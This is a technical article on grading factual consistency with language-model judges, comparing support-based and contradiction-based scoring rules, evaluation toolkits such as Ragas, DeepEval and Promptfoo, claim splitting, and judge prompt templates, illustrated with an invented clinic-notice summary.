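# Grading factual consistency with a language model: omissions, platitudes and unstated inferences

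## What a factual consistency judge checks

A factual consistency judge is a language model instructed to check whether one text, the output, agrees with another, the source. The source may be a news article, a patient's record or a few passages from a search system. The output is usually a summary, answer or report that another language model wrote from the source. Developers use these judges to compare models and to stop bad answers before anyone reads them.

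The output of better models still needs to be checked for factual consistency. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a public leaderboard from the company Vectara that measures how often models add unsupported material when they summarize a document. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent, while GPT-4.1, by then eighteen months old, had a rate of 5.6 percent.

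### What goes in and what comes out

A judge receives the source, the output and the instructions. In *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) used one of the earliest prompts of this kind. They gave ChatGPT an article and a summary, and asked it to answer yes or no to whether the two were consistent, meaning that the article supported all the information in the summary. In a second version, they asked for a score from 1 to 10.

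Later prompts set the judge varied tasks. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) has the judge list every inconsistency with a short description of each, and one of its prompts has the judge ignore omissions. For summaries of clinical records, the prompt in *AgenticSum* (2026) requires separate scores from 1 to 5 for hallucination, factual consistency, completeness and coherence, and it bars outside medical knowledge and plausible inference. Some companies now sell "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of text.

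These instructions contain the grading rules, but a judge may not follow them. Luo and colleagues describe a one-sentence summary saying that the football pundit Paul Merson was unhappy with a player's call-up to the England squad. Three human experts gave it full marks for consistency. ChatGPT gave it 1 out of 10, with the explanation that it lacked context and left out Merson's later change of mind. The prompt reserved a score of 10 for summaries containing only entailed statements and set no penalty for omissions. The model was from 2023, but the questions "Is this a fair account of the article?" and "Does this say anything the article doesn't?" are still easy to confuse.

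A judge needs the source more than either of its other two inputs. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave three judges the same claims with and without the source. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sound claims a judge passes and the share of faulty claims it catches. Guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the extra spending did not make up for the missing source.

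A judge can miss a faulty reply if it doesn't see the source passages. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its passages did not allow an answer, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge shown only this reply, which reads like proper caution, found no fault in three separate runs. When the judge also had the passages, it flagged the reply.

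A judge should check a summary against its source, not against another summary. On news articles, a judge given only a correct reference summary scored 0.552, no better than a judge given nothing to compare against. Two accurate summaries of the same article can include different facts, so a mismatch between them is weak evidence of an error. The judge does not need all of a long source, however. Kumar and colleagues found that judges given only the most relevant 11 percent still caught 98 percent of the errors they caught with the whole source.

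### The three labels

The vocabulary for verdicts comes from natural language inference, an older task in which a person or a program reads one sentence and decides whether it makes another true, false or neither. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,000 such sentence pairs. They showed workers a photograph's caption and asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The example caption in their instructions was "Two dogs are running through a field."

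| Inference label | Example sentence | Verdict on a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | Supported |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradicted |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Unmentioned |

The right-hand column names the same relations when the first text is a source and the second is a claim, meaning one checkable statement from the output. A claim is supported if the source states or entails it. It is contradicted if it cannot be true when the source is true. It is unmentioned if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. The dogs may well be puppies, and there may well be a stick, but the caption doesn't mention either.

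Entailment runs in one direction. O'Connor (2025), in the lecture slides *Factuality*, gives the example that "I saw a red cat" entails "I saw a cat". The reverse fails because the cat might have been black. Checkers therefore treat the source as the premise and the output as the claim to prove, as Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) did in *TRUE*, so an output can omit any amount of detail and still pass. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, point out that this makes the test easy to game, because a document always entails its own first sentence. A grader needs some other way to handle omissions.

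The lines between the labels are not sharp. Bowman and colleagues told their workers to use the caption *and what they knew about the world*, and even the easy example requires knowing that fields are outdoors, which isn't in the caption. When five people labeled the same pair, all five agreed in 58 percent of cases. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and only 0.60 for neutral. So people find it easier to recognize a contradiction than to decide whether a statement follows from the caption or is merely likely, and much of the difficulty in grading consistency comes from that second decision.

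### Agreement with the source is not truth

People often say "factual" when they mean "consistent with the source", but an output can be one without being the other. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of hard cases for hallucination detectors, gives the hypothetical example of a passage which says that water has a smell. A consistency judge should fail an output that calls water odorless, because this contradicts the passage even though it is true, and pass an output that repeats the passage's mistake.

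To grade truth, a judge needs some authority beyond the source, and the grade then depends on what that authority contains. For this reason, Honovich and colleagues chose a strict definition that counts only what the source says, and they excluded opinions and small talk from the grading. Maynez and colleagues reported that researchers had no consensus on true additions missing from the source, and they argued for accepting background knowledge where it makes a better summary. However, more than 90 percent of the unsupported additions from the best system they tested were wrong, which is a reason for caution.

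A model can also introduce errors by replacing facts in the source with its own knowledge. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave models false facts to put into sentences. One entry dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620 despite an instruction to preserve every value. Although 1620 is the correct year, it is an error here because it contradicts the source. Such corrections were rare, and false inputs lowered faithfulness scores only slightly overall.

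Whether the input is true can also affect the judge's scores. Kochelka and colleagues had a model, Kimi K3, score the sentences from 1 to 5 and compared its scores with their own. The judge scored the sentences higher than the human annotators did, by 0.35 points when the input was true and by 0.16 when it was false. This bias is small, but it is worrying because it slightly favors true-sounding material.

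### From counting words to asking a model

Before language models were used as judges, the usual automatic measures compared words. ROUGE, the standard measure for summaries, scores the overlap in words and phrases between an output and a reference text. BLEU, which came from machine translation, does something similar. Neither detects factual errors well. In one example from Honovich and colleagues, an article reports that the activist Phyllis Schlafly has died at 92, and a summary gives her age as 87. The summary's other eleven words could all appear in a correct version, so it could still score well on overlap.

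Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators check each of 2,500 summaries of BBC articles for unsupported material. The rank correlation between ROUGE and the annotators' labels was at most 0.20, where 1 would be perfect. A model trained on natural language inference reached 0.43, which is still only moderate.

*TRUE*, by Honovich and colleagues, compares measures on eleven datasets by how often they rank a consistent text above an inconsistent one, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance. In the paper's appendix, one form of ROUGE, a word-overlap measure, scored 47.5 percent on the BBC summaries and 49.9 percent on claims about Wikipedia, while an inference model scored 77.9 and 93.2 percent. Word overlap did well on one dataset of chatbot replies, where the ungrounded replies happened to share few words with the source.

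Human checking avoids this weakness, but it is slow and expensive. O'Connor's slides reproduce a cost estimate from the 2023 work on FActScore, a method that checks a text fact by fact. By that estimate, human evaluation of 6,500 generated texts would have cost $26,000, or $4 each. Annotators needed about 25 minutes for three texts.

A general-purpose language model was attractive because it needed no training for the task. Luo and colleagues tried ChatGPT on six datasets of summaries in March 2023. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, it beat every earlier checker on three of them and was beaten on the other three. It was more likely to miss an inconsistency than to reject a consistent summary. On five of the six datasets it passed more than 95 percent of the consistent summaries, but it also passed many inconsistent ones. One of these was a sentence that omitted the words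 "half of" and so doubled a company's income from welfare recipients.

Developers then trained small models just for this task, and some of them matched GPT-4 by 2024. Decision models followed in 2026. As of November 2026, they hold the top five places on the leaderboard of LLM-AggreFact, a test with 29,320 claims that people have labelled against source documents. The best has a balanced accuracy of 79.5 percent. Hobbs and Hinson, who work for a company that has its own checker, combined three models and got almost the same figure. Two of the three were decision models. On their own, each passed about 89 percent of the supported claims and caught about 67 percent of the unsupported ones, so they still lean towards accepting claims, as ChatGPT did.

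The scores behind an overall figure like 79.5 vary widely by dataset. The same leading systems score around 90 on one of the eleven datasets and around 60 on another. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark for reading long documents, five judges' agreement with human labels on fact-level judgments ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, where 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect. *DocScope* describes that task as largely saturated for leading models.

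Some of the remaining disagreement comes from errors in the human labels. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people re-examined cases where models and the original labels disagreed. They settled on "hallucination" in 83 percent of these cases in one dataset and 73 percent in another, and the models' measured accuracy rose when the new labels replaced the old ones. Honovich and colleagues found in 2022 that 35 of 80 examples misjudged by all three of their best measures had wrong labels. Models now do much of the routine labelling, but someone still has to decide which label is right, and that depends on the labelling rules.

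### The clinic's refrigerator

A short invented example makes it possible to see what the rules do. The source is a notice from a clinic:

> The clinic's vaccine refrigerator failed on the night of 3 March. Staff found it at 14°C the next morning. All 120 doses were discarded. The manufacturer will replace the unit by 20 March. Until then patients should go to the county hospital.

A language model has summarized it in five sentences, each of which makes one claim:

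| | Claim in the output | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clinic's vaccine refrigerator failed in March. | Supported |
| 2 | Staff discarded all 120 doses. | Supported |
| 3 | The replacement is due by 30 March. | Contradicted |
| 4 | The heat had spoiled the doses. | Unmentioned: an unstated inference |
| 5 | Safe vaccine storage is important. | Unmentioned: a platitude |

Claim 1 is vaguer than the source but consistent with it, because a failure on 3 March is a failure in March. Claim 2 names the staff where the source names nobody, but an ordinary reader would assume the same. Claim 3 is inconsistent with the source because it gives the deadline as 30 March instead of 20 March, even though a unit that arrives by 20 March has also arrived by 30 March.

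Claims 4 and 5 are both unmentioned, but for different reasons. Claim 4 is an unstated inference, a conclusion that the source makes likely but neither states nor strictly entails. The staff threw out warm vaccines, so presumably the warmth had ruined them, but the staff may have done this as a precaution, without knowing whether the vaccines still worked. Claim 5 would fit a notice about any clinic on any day. It is a platitude, a statement so general that almost no source could contradict it.

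The output also omits the temperature of 14°C and the advice to go to the county hospital, which is the only thing in the notice that a patient has to act on. Neither omission gets a label in the table, because the labels apply only to claims the output makes.

Two graders could accept every label here and still score this output differently, because defensible scoring rules give results from 0 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

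## Contradicted by the source or merely not supported by it

Most graders would pass claims 1 and 2 in the clinic summary and fail claim 3. Claims 4 and 5 are harder because the source doesn't mention them. A grader needs a rule for such claims, and two are obvious. Under the support standard, a claim passes only if the source supports it, while under the contradiction standard, it passes unless the source contradicts it.

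If the score is the share of claims that pass, the two rules give these formulas:

> support score = supported claims / all claims
>
> contradiction score = (supported claims + unmentioned claims) / all claims

| Claim | Label | Support standard | Contradiction standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The refrigerator failed in March | Supported | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Staff discarded all 120 doses | Supported | Pass | Pass |
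| 3. The replacement is due by 30 March | Contradicted | Fail | Fail |
| 4. The heat had spoiled the doses | Unmentioned | Fail | Pass |
| 5. Safe vaccine storage is important | Unmentioned | Fail | Pass |
| Score | | 2/5 = 0.4 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

Both columns use the same labels, so the gap between them comes entirely from the rule. For any output, it equals the share of claims that the source doesn't mention, which here is two out of five. The choice of rule therefore matters much more for a model that adds things than for one that sticks closely to its source.

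The two scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose the model adds five more details about the clinic, such as the year it opened, and the notice mentions none of them. The support score falls from 0.4 to 0.2, while the contradiction score rises from 0.8 to 0.9. A developer who chooses between models by their contradiction scores may favor the one that pads its answers with unsupported details.

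Gaps in the source also raise the contradiction score. If the source given to the judge omits the sentence about 20 March, claim 3 changes from contradicted to unmentioned. The support score stays at 0.4, but the contradiction score rises to a perfect 1.0.

### What researchers tell human raters

Researchers who collect human ratings have used both standards. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) used the support standard in *SummEval*, for which they collected ratings of 1,600 summaries of news articles. They defined a consistent summary as one that contains only statements the source entails.

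The guidelines in *LongEval* (2023), for rating summaries of long documents, apply the same standard to true additions. In their example, the source mentions that chicken contains vitamin C, and the summary replaces chicken with apples. Raters should mark this as incorrect even though apples do contain vitamin C, because the source never discusses apples. The guidelines are a little looser about inferences and accept a statement that the source "heavily implied".

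The crowd workers in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) instead had to decide whether a summary was consistent with the facts in the article, without contradicting or misrepresenting any. A rater who followed this instruction could reasonably pass the apples example.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) used a middle rule. Its raters checked each claim against the source first, but they could use credible outside references for general knowledge that the source assumes. Under this rule, claim 5 in the clinic summary would pass because guidance on storing vaccines is easy to find, but claim 4 would fail because no outside reference covers what happened in this refrigerator. The summary would score 0.6.

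### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Ragas and DeepEval are widely used open-source toolkits for testing applications built on language models. Both offer a "faithfulness" score from 0 to 1 that compares an answer with the passages a search system retrieved for it, but the two toolkits use different standards.

Ragas' documentation page *Faithfulness* defines the score as the number of claims the passages support, divided by the total number of claims. In its worked example, a passage gives Einstein's date of birth as 14 March 1879, and an answer gives his birthplace as Germany and his birthday as 20 March. Only the birthplace passes, so the score is 0.5. This example doesn't show whether a claim fails when it merely lacks support or only when it contradicts the passage, because the wrong date contradicts the passage and would fail under either rule.

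*Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (Meshkov, 2026) gives a better example. The passage lists the symptoms of a heart attack as chest pain, shortness of breath, nausea and cold sweat. The answer gives the first three and adds fever. Ragas scores the answer 0.75 because the passage doesn't mention fever, while the contradiction standard would give it 1.0.

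DeepEval's *Faithfulness* uses a similar formula, truthful claims divided by all claims, but it counts a claim as truthful if it does not contradict any fact in the passages. By default, then, it applies the contradiction standard. Turning on the `penalize_ambiguous_claims` setting makes unmentioned claims fail as well, which turns the score into a support score.

The clinic summary would therefore get 0.4 from Ragas and 0.8 from DeepEval, if both judges assign the right labels. DeepEval's default pass mark is 0.5, so the summary would pass. It would fail if a developer switched to Ragas and kept the same pass mark.

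The difference can be much larger than this. *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, by the developer eyanpen, describes a system that answered a question about how a 5G network sets up a data session. The answer was long and technical, but the search had found little more than section headings from the relevant standards. DeepEval's judge can label a claim "yes", "no" or "idk" (for "I don't know"), and its prompt reserves "no" for direct contradictions. The judge labeled all 20 claims "idk", and the answer scored a perfect 1.00, with the explanation that it "fully aligns" with the passages. With the penalty switched on, the same labels give a score of 0.00.

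DeepEval's documentation is inconsistent on this point. According to its FAQ, a true claim counts as unfaithful if the retrieved text doesn't contain it. This is wrong for the default settings, under which such a claim passes because it contradicts nothing. An older version of the page, published by Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, was clearer, describing the metric as "more concerned with contradictions".

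DeepEval now also has a mode that mixes the standards. A model called Jev answers three questions about the whole output: whether the passages support every claim, whether no claim contradicts them, and how much of the output they support overall. The first question has twice the weight of each of the others. For the clinic summary, a perfect judge would give 0 for the first two questions. If it gave 0.4 for the third, the result would be 0.4/4 = 0.1. The same DeepEval metric can therefore score this summary at 0.8, 0.4 or 0.1, depending on the settings.

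Published definitions of faithfulness differ. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* uses the support formula. But Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations*, a guide to using Ragas with Datadog's monitoring software, describes Ragas' score as the number of contradicting statements divided by the number of all statements. Taken literally, this would give the clinic summary 0.2, and a higher score would be worse. Axion, another toolkit with a faithfulness metric, gives a claim without evidence 0 points by default and −1 in a strict mode.

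A tool's name or short description is therefore not enough to tell which standard it applies. A quick test is to give the tool an output with one claim the source supports, one it contradicts and one it doesn't mention. A score near 0.33 suggests the support standard, and one near 0.67 suggests the contradiction standard.

Developers who write their own judge should have it return all three labels. This lets them compute both scores from one run and see whether a low score comes from errors or from additions. Ragas' judge returns only 1 or 0 for each claim, so a wrong date and a fact the source doesn't mention look the same in its results.

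### Five categories for a whole answer

Some tools compare an answer with a reference answer instead of a source. Promptfoo, another open-source testing tool, has a check of this kind, which its developers based on one from OpenAI. As Promptfoo's *Evaluating factuality* explains, the judge puts the whole answer into one of five categories:

| Category | Reference answer | Answer to grade | Default score |
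|---|---|---|---|
| Subset | Paris is the capital of France and has a population of 2.1 million. | Paris is the capital of France. | 1 |
| Superset | Paris is the capital of France. | Paris is the capital of France and home to the Eiffel Tower. | 1 |
| Same details | The Earth orbits the Sun. | The Sun is orbited by the Earth. | 1 |
| Disagreement | Paris is the capital of France. | Lyon is the capital of France. | 0 |
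| Immaterial difference | The distance from Earth to the Moon is 384,400 km. | The Moon is about 384,000 km from Earth. | 1 |

An answer that only leaves things out is a subset of the reference, and one that only adds things is a superset. Both get full marks by default, and only an answer that disagrees with the reference fails. This applies the contradiction standard to the whole answer at once. If the clinic notice were the reference, the summary would score 0 because claim 3 disagrees with it. The check is harsher than either formula in that respect, since one contradiction loses every point.

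Now suppose someone corrects the date in claim 3. The summary still leaves out the temperature and the county hospital, and it still adds claims 4 and 5, so it is neither a subset nor a superset, and none of the other categories really fits either. With the default scores this does little harm, because every category except disagreement is worth 1. But developers can change the scores, and one configuration in the documentation gives 1 for a subset, 0.8 for a superset and 0.7 for an immaterial difference. The result would then depend on which ill-fitting category the judge picked.

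Promptfoo advises developers to lower the superset score if they worry about incorrect additions, and the subset score if they need complete answers. But any score above 0 counts as a pass, so a superset score of 0.8 changes how answers rank without making any of them fail. A developer who wants additions to fail has to set the superset score to 0.

The superset category is also hard to apply using the reference alone. In the example, the addition about the Eiffel Tower is accurate, but nothing in the reference shows this, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge or assume the addition is true.

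### Agreement with human ratings

If one standard agreed better with human judgment, that would be a reason to prefer it. Meshkov compared Ragas and DeepEval with several sets of human ratings, including the expert ratings of consistency from *SummEval*. To keep high scores from dominating, Meshkov sorted the summaries into five bands by human score and aimed to draw equally from each, which left 172 summaries. Both toolkits used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

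The rank correlation with the experts was 0.676 for Ragas (95 percent confidence interval 0.571 to 0.762) and 0.395 for DeepEval (0.251 to 0.525). The intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Meshkov's own method, which uses five levels of verdict and an adjustable average called a power mean, reached 0.667.

Fabbri and colleagues told their raters to use the support standard, which penalizes claims the source doesn't mention. The results of a tool that accepts such claims will therefore differ from the raters' judgments, but this difference doesn't show that people prefer the support standard.

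The instruction visibly affected the ratings. Many of the human-written reference summaries that came with the news articles contained links or teasers for other articles. The experts treated these as hallucinations because they weren't in the article being summarized. The reference summaries averaged 4.47 out of 5 for consistency, while a program that copied an article's first three sentences averaged 4.98. If the experts had penalized only contradictions, most of the links and teasers would probably have passed.

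The toolkits differ in their prompts as well as their standard, and DeepEval can first extract a list of facts from the source, which adds another step where it can miss something. It is also unclear which labels DeepEval's judge used in this comparison. Meshkov describes them as "fully", "partially" and "not", but eyanpen found "yes", "no" and "idk". Meshkov's comparison has only one DeepEval result for each set of ratings. A cleaner experiment would score the same DeepEval verdicts twice, once without the penalty for unmentioned claims and once with it.

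Another of Meshkov's tests comes closer to isolating the rule. It kept the same verdicts but removed the method's extra penalty for claims with no support at all, and the correlation with the *SummEval* ratings fell from 0.667 to 0.610. We would expect this drop if the raters were penalizing unsupported claims, but it doesn't show what raters with other instructions would do.

Meshkov's results for chatbot replies are less clear, because the better tool depends on whether one cares about the order of the replies or the size of the error. On 198 replies, the correlation with human ratings of how well a reply kept to its context was 0.171 for Ragas and −0.052 for DeepEval. Neither tool is useful for ranking replies, but DeepEval's scores were closer to the human scores on average, with a mean error of 0.367 against 0.516 for Ragas.

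Raters may not apply a written standard even when it is clear. Fabbri and colleagues gave crowd workers the same instructions as experts and found almost no correlation between the two groups' scores. One reference summary about the footballer Radamel Falcao ended by inviting readers to click for the latest Manchester United news. The experts gave it an average consistency score of 2.0, while the crowd workers gave it 3.6.

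Researchers can also blur the two standards. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave two judges the *SummEval* definition word for word, but paraphrased it themselves as whether any statement contradicts the source. The rubric they wrote for the judges gives 2 out of 5 for several unsupported or distorted claims and 1 for claims that directly contradict the article, and the clinic summary fits both descriptions.

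### Which standard suits which job

The support standard is the better choice for summaries. Readers take each sentence of a summary as a report of what the document contains, and they usually can't tell which sentences the model added. Even a true addition therefore misleads them about the document. Maynez and colleagues also found that many additions aren't true.

The same reasoning applies to a system that is supposed to answer only from retrieved passages. A test from DataRobot, a company that sells AI software, deliberately counts a correct answer as a hallucination if the passage doesn't contain it. The developer wants to know whether the model relies on the passages, and a model that answers from memory isn't doing so, even if its answer is correct.

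The main drawback of the support standard is that judges sometimes apply it too literally. In another case from eyanpen, the passages described step by step what several parts of the network do, and the answer concluded that the process needs close cooperation between them. The judge labeled this claim "idk" because the passages didn't state it directly. With the penalty on, the system would lose points for summarizing, which is part of its job. One remedy is to tell the judge to count a fair summary of details in the source as supported. eyanpen warns that this changes the criterion, so it calls for some care.

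Open advice is different, because the source is not meant to contain everything a good answer could include. Meshkov gives the example of a support assistant that tells a customer to restart the router, check the cables and perhaps check the account balance. The standard procedure covers only the first two suggestions, so the support score is 0.67. Meshkov thinks an expert would give 0.8 to 0.9, since the third suggestion is reasonable. That estimate is plausible but untested. The contradiction standard gives 1.0, which seems closer to the right score.

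The contradiction standard works for advice only if the source covers the subject. The 5G answer got a perfect score because section headings can contradict very few claims. Developers who use this standard should report, alongside the score, the share of claims that the source doesn't mention, because a high score means very little if most claims are in that group.

The contradiction standard is also a poor choice where a mistake could hurt someone. If an assistant names a drug dose and the source gives none, the claim passes. A developer can require the source to support claims about doses, money or legal duties, and require only that other claims not contradict it.

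Neither standard reflects how serious an error is, because the score averages the verdicts on individual claims. In another of Meshkov's examples, a medical assistant lists three correct symptoms of a heart attack and then recommends seeing a therapist, although the source calls for immediate hospitalization. The recommendation contradicts the source, so it fails under both standards, and the answer scores 0.75 under each.

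The contradiction standard is usually better when the reference is incomplete. Reference answers are often a single sentence, and a good answer may contain much more. An answer that matches a one-fact reference and adds nine true facts gets a support score of 0.1, and each further true fact lowers the score.

However, nine false additions would also pass if the reference didn't contradict them. If the developer wrote the reference from a longer document, the judge can check the additions against that document under the support standard. Without such a document, the score shows only that the answer agrees with the reference on the points both cover.

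## Splitting the text into claims and writing the judge's instructions

Both standards count claims, so someone first has to decide what qualifies as one claim. This is easy in the clinic summary, where each sentence makes a single point. Most real outputs put several points in one sentence, so the score depends on how the sentences are split.

### From output to labels

The usual first step is to have a language model list the claims in the output. Suppose a summary of the clinic notice contained the sentence "It failed overnight, so staff discarded all 120 doses." A good list would have three entries: the clinic's vaccine refrigerator failed overnight, staff discarded all 120 doses, and they discarded them because the refrigerator failed. The third is easy to miss because only the word "so" expresses it.

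The first entry replaces "it" with a noun because "It failed overnight", seen alone, doesn't identify what failed. The splitting prompt in *FactReasoner* (2025) includes this instruction, along with instructions to add nothing and keep any errors in the text. If the model corrected 30 March to 20 March while listing the claims, the judge would never see the error. To prevent this, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) has the model copy claims word for word, although this also keeps the pronouns. A useful rule in *The Warrant Gap* (2026) requires every name, number, date, place and qualifier to appear in at least one claim, so that none is lost.

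Models follow such instructions well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had taken from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, 13 made no sense without their context, and the model had missed three others. The responses were about people, science and geography, which probably split into claims more cleanly than an argument or a story would.

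The judge then compares each claim with the source. If the source is long, it helps to find the relevant passage for each claim. In the fact-checking experiments in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims raised balanced accuracy by 4.9 points on one dataset when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. When all the smaller claims came with the same evidence, that gain almost disappeared, and accuracy on another dataset fell by 5.2 points.

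Finally, the judge copies the words from the source that support or contradict the claim and gives it a label. A simple program can check that the quotation occurs in the source. This catches invented quotations, but not real ones that fail to support the claim.

### One verdict or many

The alternative is to ask for one verdict on the whole output, which is simpler and often cheaper. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting each claim into its two to four component facts multiplied the cost by two to four and hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy. The cost rises because the judge rereads the source for every fact. Checking 20 claims separately against a source of 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process) means reading 50,000 tokens.

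Putting all the claims into one request avoids most of this overhead. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared judges that listed and checked all the claims in one request with judges that gave a single verdict without listing claims. Depending on the dataset, the judges that listed claims used between 28 fewer and 293 more tokens per answer than the others.

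Listing claims also helped with contradictions. On common misconceptions, it matched or beat the single verdict for all four models, and Gemini Flash Lite's accuracy rose from 93 to 96 percent. But when an answer also had to be complete, listing its claims lowered accuracy by 7 to 16 points on one dataset, because the list doesn't show what the answer left out.

Whether splitting helps also depends on the checker. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tested this in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, using claims from Wikipedia. Splitting the claims into very small facts raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, a weak checker, from 54.8 to 56.9 percent, but lowered that of MiniCheck, a stronger one, from 80.0 to 71.1 percent. Small claims are easier to check, but each split can introduce an error, and a strong checker has less to gain from easier claims. They also searched for evidence separately for each claim,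 so some of the drop may come from bad searches, which wouldn't affect a judge that already has the source.

A single verdict on a whole text can miss one error among many correct statements. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when a claim contained several facts, the checker tended to accept the whole claim on evidence for only part of it.

People also seem to average over sentences when they label a summary. Most benchmarks assume that a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but they collect only one human label per summary. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five models judge summaries sentence by sentence and compared the results with the human labels on four benchmarks. On two benchmarks, the human labels tracked the average of the sentence verdicts better than the one-error rule for all five models.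 On the other two, this was true for three of the five. They also re-checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had called faithful, and found that 61 were unfaithful. Some of a strict judge's apparent false alarms may therefore be errors that the human raters missed or forgave.

### What splitting breaks

Hu and colleagues give an example of how splitting a text into claims can lose information. A passage about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, ends with the statement that its success will depend on factors including its performance in combat. One splitting method produced the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which names neither the aircraft nor what the factor affects. Another method dropped the sentence. Adding a second prompt to find such errors and redo the split raised balanced accuracy on one set of chatbot answers from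 57.9 to 67.0 percent, with GPT-4o-mini as the checker.

Splitting can also separate a claim from its qualifiers. "The drug works in adults under 60" becomes a different claim if "under 60" ends up in another entry. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps simple facts short but attaches the conditions to complex ones, which seems better than always making claims as small as possible.

Some errors lie only in how claims fit together. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) took summaries of books and television episodes, shuffled the events and had a model rewrite them as a smooth story in the new order. In one original summary, Mike's violence comes before a breakup and Amy's later outing with John. The reordered version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence, even though each event is still true on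 its own.

When GPT-4o-mini read the complete texts, it ranked the true version above a false one 64 percent of the time. When it checked separate facts, it scored 50 percent, the same as guessing. Splitting had removed the only evidence of the error, although reading the whole text was not very reliable either. Checking the order of events as well let Zheng and colleagues improve on the existing claim-splitting methods by more than 8 points.

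A text can mislead even when its facts and their order are right, because readers infer more than it states. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, points out that splitting a passage into claims can preserve its truth but lose what it implies.

The split also changes the score. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the method. The clinic summary shows how much this can matter. Suppose a finer split divides each of the first three claims in two:

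- The refrigerator failed, and the failure was in March.
- Staff discarded all the doses, and there were 120 of them.
- The clinic will get a replacement, and it is due by 30 March.

There are now eight claims, of which five are supported, one is contradicted and two are unmentioned. The support score rises from 0.4 to 5/8, or about 0.63, and the contradiction score from 0.8 to 7/8, or about 0.88, although neither the summary nor the rules have changed. Scores are therefore comparable only if the same method, and preferably the same model, split all the outputs.

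### How wording moves the errors

The most useful experiment on judge prompts comes from FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark in which models answer requests using only a supplied document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as accurate only if the prompt and document support every claim that needs support. A separate filter rejects evasive answers. The benchmark uses three judge models because models tend to rate their own responses more favorably.

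Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompt templates with each judge on 402 responses that people had labelled. Two templates have the judge give each sentence one of four labels and return the results as JSON, a format that programs can read:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The document entails the sentence | Apples are red. |
| Unsupported | The document does not entail it | Bananas are cheaper than apples. |
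| Contradictory | The document shows it to be false | Bananas are green. |
| No attribution needed | There is no fact to check, as in a greeting, question or opinion | Enjoy your fruit! |

The document in this example says only that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. The first three labels correspond to supported, unmentioned and contradicted, and the fourth keeps a judge from failing a response for being polite. A third template adds a second check to this procedure, and the other four ask for different kinds of verdict. With GPT-4o as the judge, the results were:

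| Template | What the judge does | False passes | False alarms | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON with double-check | Labels each sentence, then checks it against its quotation alone | 18% | 39% | 64% | 58 |
| JSON | Labels each sentence under strict rules | 32% | 17% | 81% | 70 |
| JSON (alternative) | Labels each sentence under looser rules | 53% | 12% | 82% | 67 |
| Span-level | Checks one part of the response at a time | 65% | 10% | 82% | 63 |
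| Implicit span-level | Lists and labels all sentences, then gives a verdict | 87% | 3% | 84% | 55 |
| Response-level | Reasons step by step to one verdict | 94% | 1% | 85% | 52 |
| SimpleQA | Uses a template named after a test of short factual answers | 98% | 1% | 84% | 47 |

False passes are the share of bad responses that the judge accepted, and false alarms are the share of good responses that it rejected. The same model could grade severely or accept almost everything, depending on the prompt. In both the response-level template and the JSON templates, the judge is instructed to fail anything it cannot verify, but GPT-4o still passed 94 percent of the bad responses with the response-level template. The use of the contradiction standard in some prompts therefore doesn't explain this difference.

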